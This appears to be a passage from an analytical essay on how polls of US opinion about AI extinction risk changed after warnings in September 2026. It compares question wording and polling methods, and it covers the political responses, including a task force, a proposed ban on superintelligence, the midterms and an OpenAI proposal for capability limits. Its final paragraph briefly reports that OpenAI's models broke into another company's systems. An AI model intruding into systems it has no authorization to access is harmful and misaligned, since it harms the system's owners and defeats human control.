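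This is the clearest evidence so far of how much a risk level and a risk ranking can differ. The September coverage is a useful test because agenda-setting theory predicts that more coverage would raise the 6%, whatever happened to the 27%.

### The September polls

Three polls soon after the warnings found widespread fear. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw very little or no risk (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed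 them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

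It is tempting to put these results in order and read them as a trend.

| Poll | When | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| *The Argument* | May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| *Politico*/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
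| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls in the table asked different questions, which probably explains why fear of extinction appears to halve in about seven months and then more than double in fifteen weeks. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably call that unlikely, describe it as a moderate risk and be very concerned about it. *The Argument* also surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

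SmarterArticles compared the first and third rows and concluded that "the belief rose on cue". The comparison can't support that, because the result depends on which answers count as thinking extinction likely. If only "almost certain" and "significant" counted, the *Politico* figure would be 37%, and the same two polls would show a fall of 16 points.

How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes every poll that relied on online panels anyone can join, because they can give badly distorted results. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Roser includes Quinnipiac, which dials random telephone numbers. The 73% is therefore probably the most trustworthy of the four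 figures as a measure of how Americans would answer, though "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will destroy".

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question, as Quinnipiac did in 2026. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). After the September warnings, 53% expected this.

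Opinion on this question had become more negative over the previous year, then did not change during the heaviest coverage of extinction so far. The March sample was 1,397 people. If the September sample was a similar size, the difference between the two polls has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. The question is also about daily life, and someone might become much more afraid of extinction and still find AI useful at work. The result therefore suggests that the public did not turn against AI in general in September, but it does not show whether fear of extinction rose.

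YouGov has asked people several times since 2023 how much they worry that AI will wipe out humanity, using the same question each time. The table combines the shares who were very or somewhat concerned, from YouGov's first large poll, YouGov (2023) and MarketingProfs.

| Date | Adults surveyed | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

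The first poll came just after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training made headlines. Concern then fell by 10 points over twenty months, much as American opposition to reactors subsided after Three Mile Island. The decline fits the idea that coverage raises fear temporarily. But without a poll from before the letter, nobody can tell whether the letter raised concern.

YouGov (2025) reported that concern was rising again by the middle of 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from 15 September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one week in September.

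If news coverage alone had caused the increase, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they saw different news or followed politicians who dismissed the danger. Trump's dismissal in September can't fully explain the divide, because Pew had already found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about AI in June, by 56% to 49%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on a different question. In its poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

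### Where extinction ranks

In late September, Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The question doesn't separate present harms from existential risk, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would belong to the first group. But the result suggests that most people feared human misuse of AI more than the scenario Coxon and Hubinger had in mind, even after three weeks of headlines about that scenario.

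Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks AI against other dangers. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming politics came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI had never been in the top ten before. Fear of AI replacing people at work was in the top 25. Chapman published these results on 20 October but collected the answers in the spring, so they are a baseline from before the September warnings. They suggest that AI had climbed the public's list of fears mainly because of its effects on society.

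Repeating *The Argument*'s question about top issues would be the most direct test of agenda-setting, but nobody seems to have done so since September. SmarterArticles argues that extinction still doesn't move people, citing a March 2026 Gallup survey in which AI was not among the sixteen worries listed. But respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list. The post's other evidence is a London march of about 300 people, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever. That march took place in February, so its size can't measure how people responded to the September warnings.

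### Announcements and rules

Trump at first rejected the warnings. When reporters asked about extinction on 11 September, he said his concern was that the United States might not win the AI race. A few days later he called the fears a hoax. On 4 October, however, he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By November he was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but telling foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His tone had softened, but neither the task force nor his remarks required AI companies to do anything.

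Some members of Congress wanted much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it did not begin as a response to the warnings. While the story was at its height, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

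The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties in the November midterm elections had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. So two months after the extinction warnings, politicians were still talking to voters mostly about present harms. They may have read the same kind of message tests as AI safety campaigners, in which messages about jobs and children did well and messages about extinction did badly.

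WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, an AI policy publication, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had probably not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly, and Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

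On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. For now the limits are an idea under discussion between competitors, and no regulator could enforce them.

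As of 5 December 2026, none of these responses had become a binding rule. The American laws that bind companies on catastrophic risk, in California and New York, date from 2025.

Most Americans support safety standards for AI, but they are more divided on whether to slow or stop its development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% wanted to pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

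It is too early to tell from the lack of new rules whether coverage affects law. Less than three months have passed since Coxon's resignation, and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. The Take It Down Act had almost no opponents and still took eleven months from introduction to signature. California took a year to go from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53. Even the EU's ban on nudification tools, which legislators could add to a bill already under negotiation, took about four months from the first proposal in Parliament to its entry into force.

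If Congress passes a law on extreme risks in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because several events that could each lead to one happened within five months. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. In September, news coverage surged and the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. Opposition from companies had done much to weaken earlier bills. The elections then changed who controls Congress.
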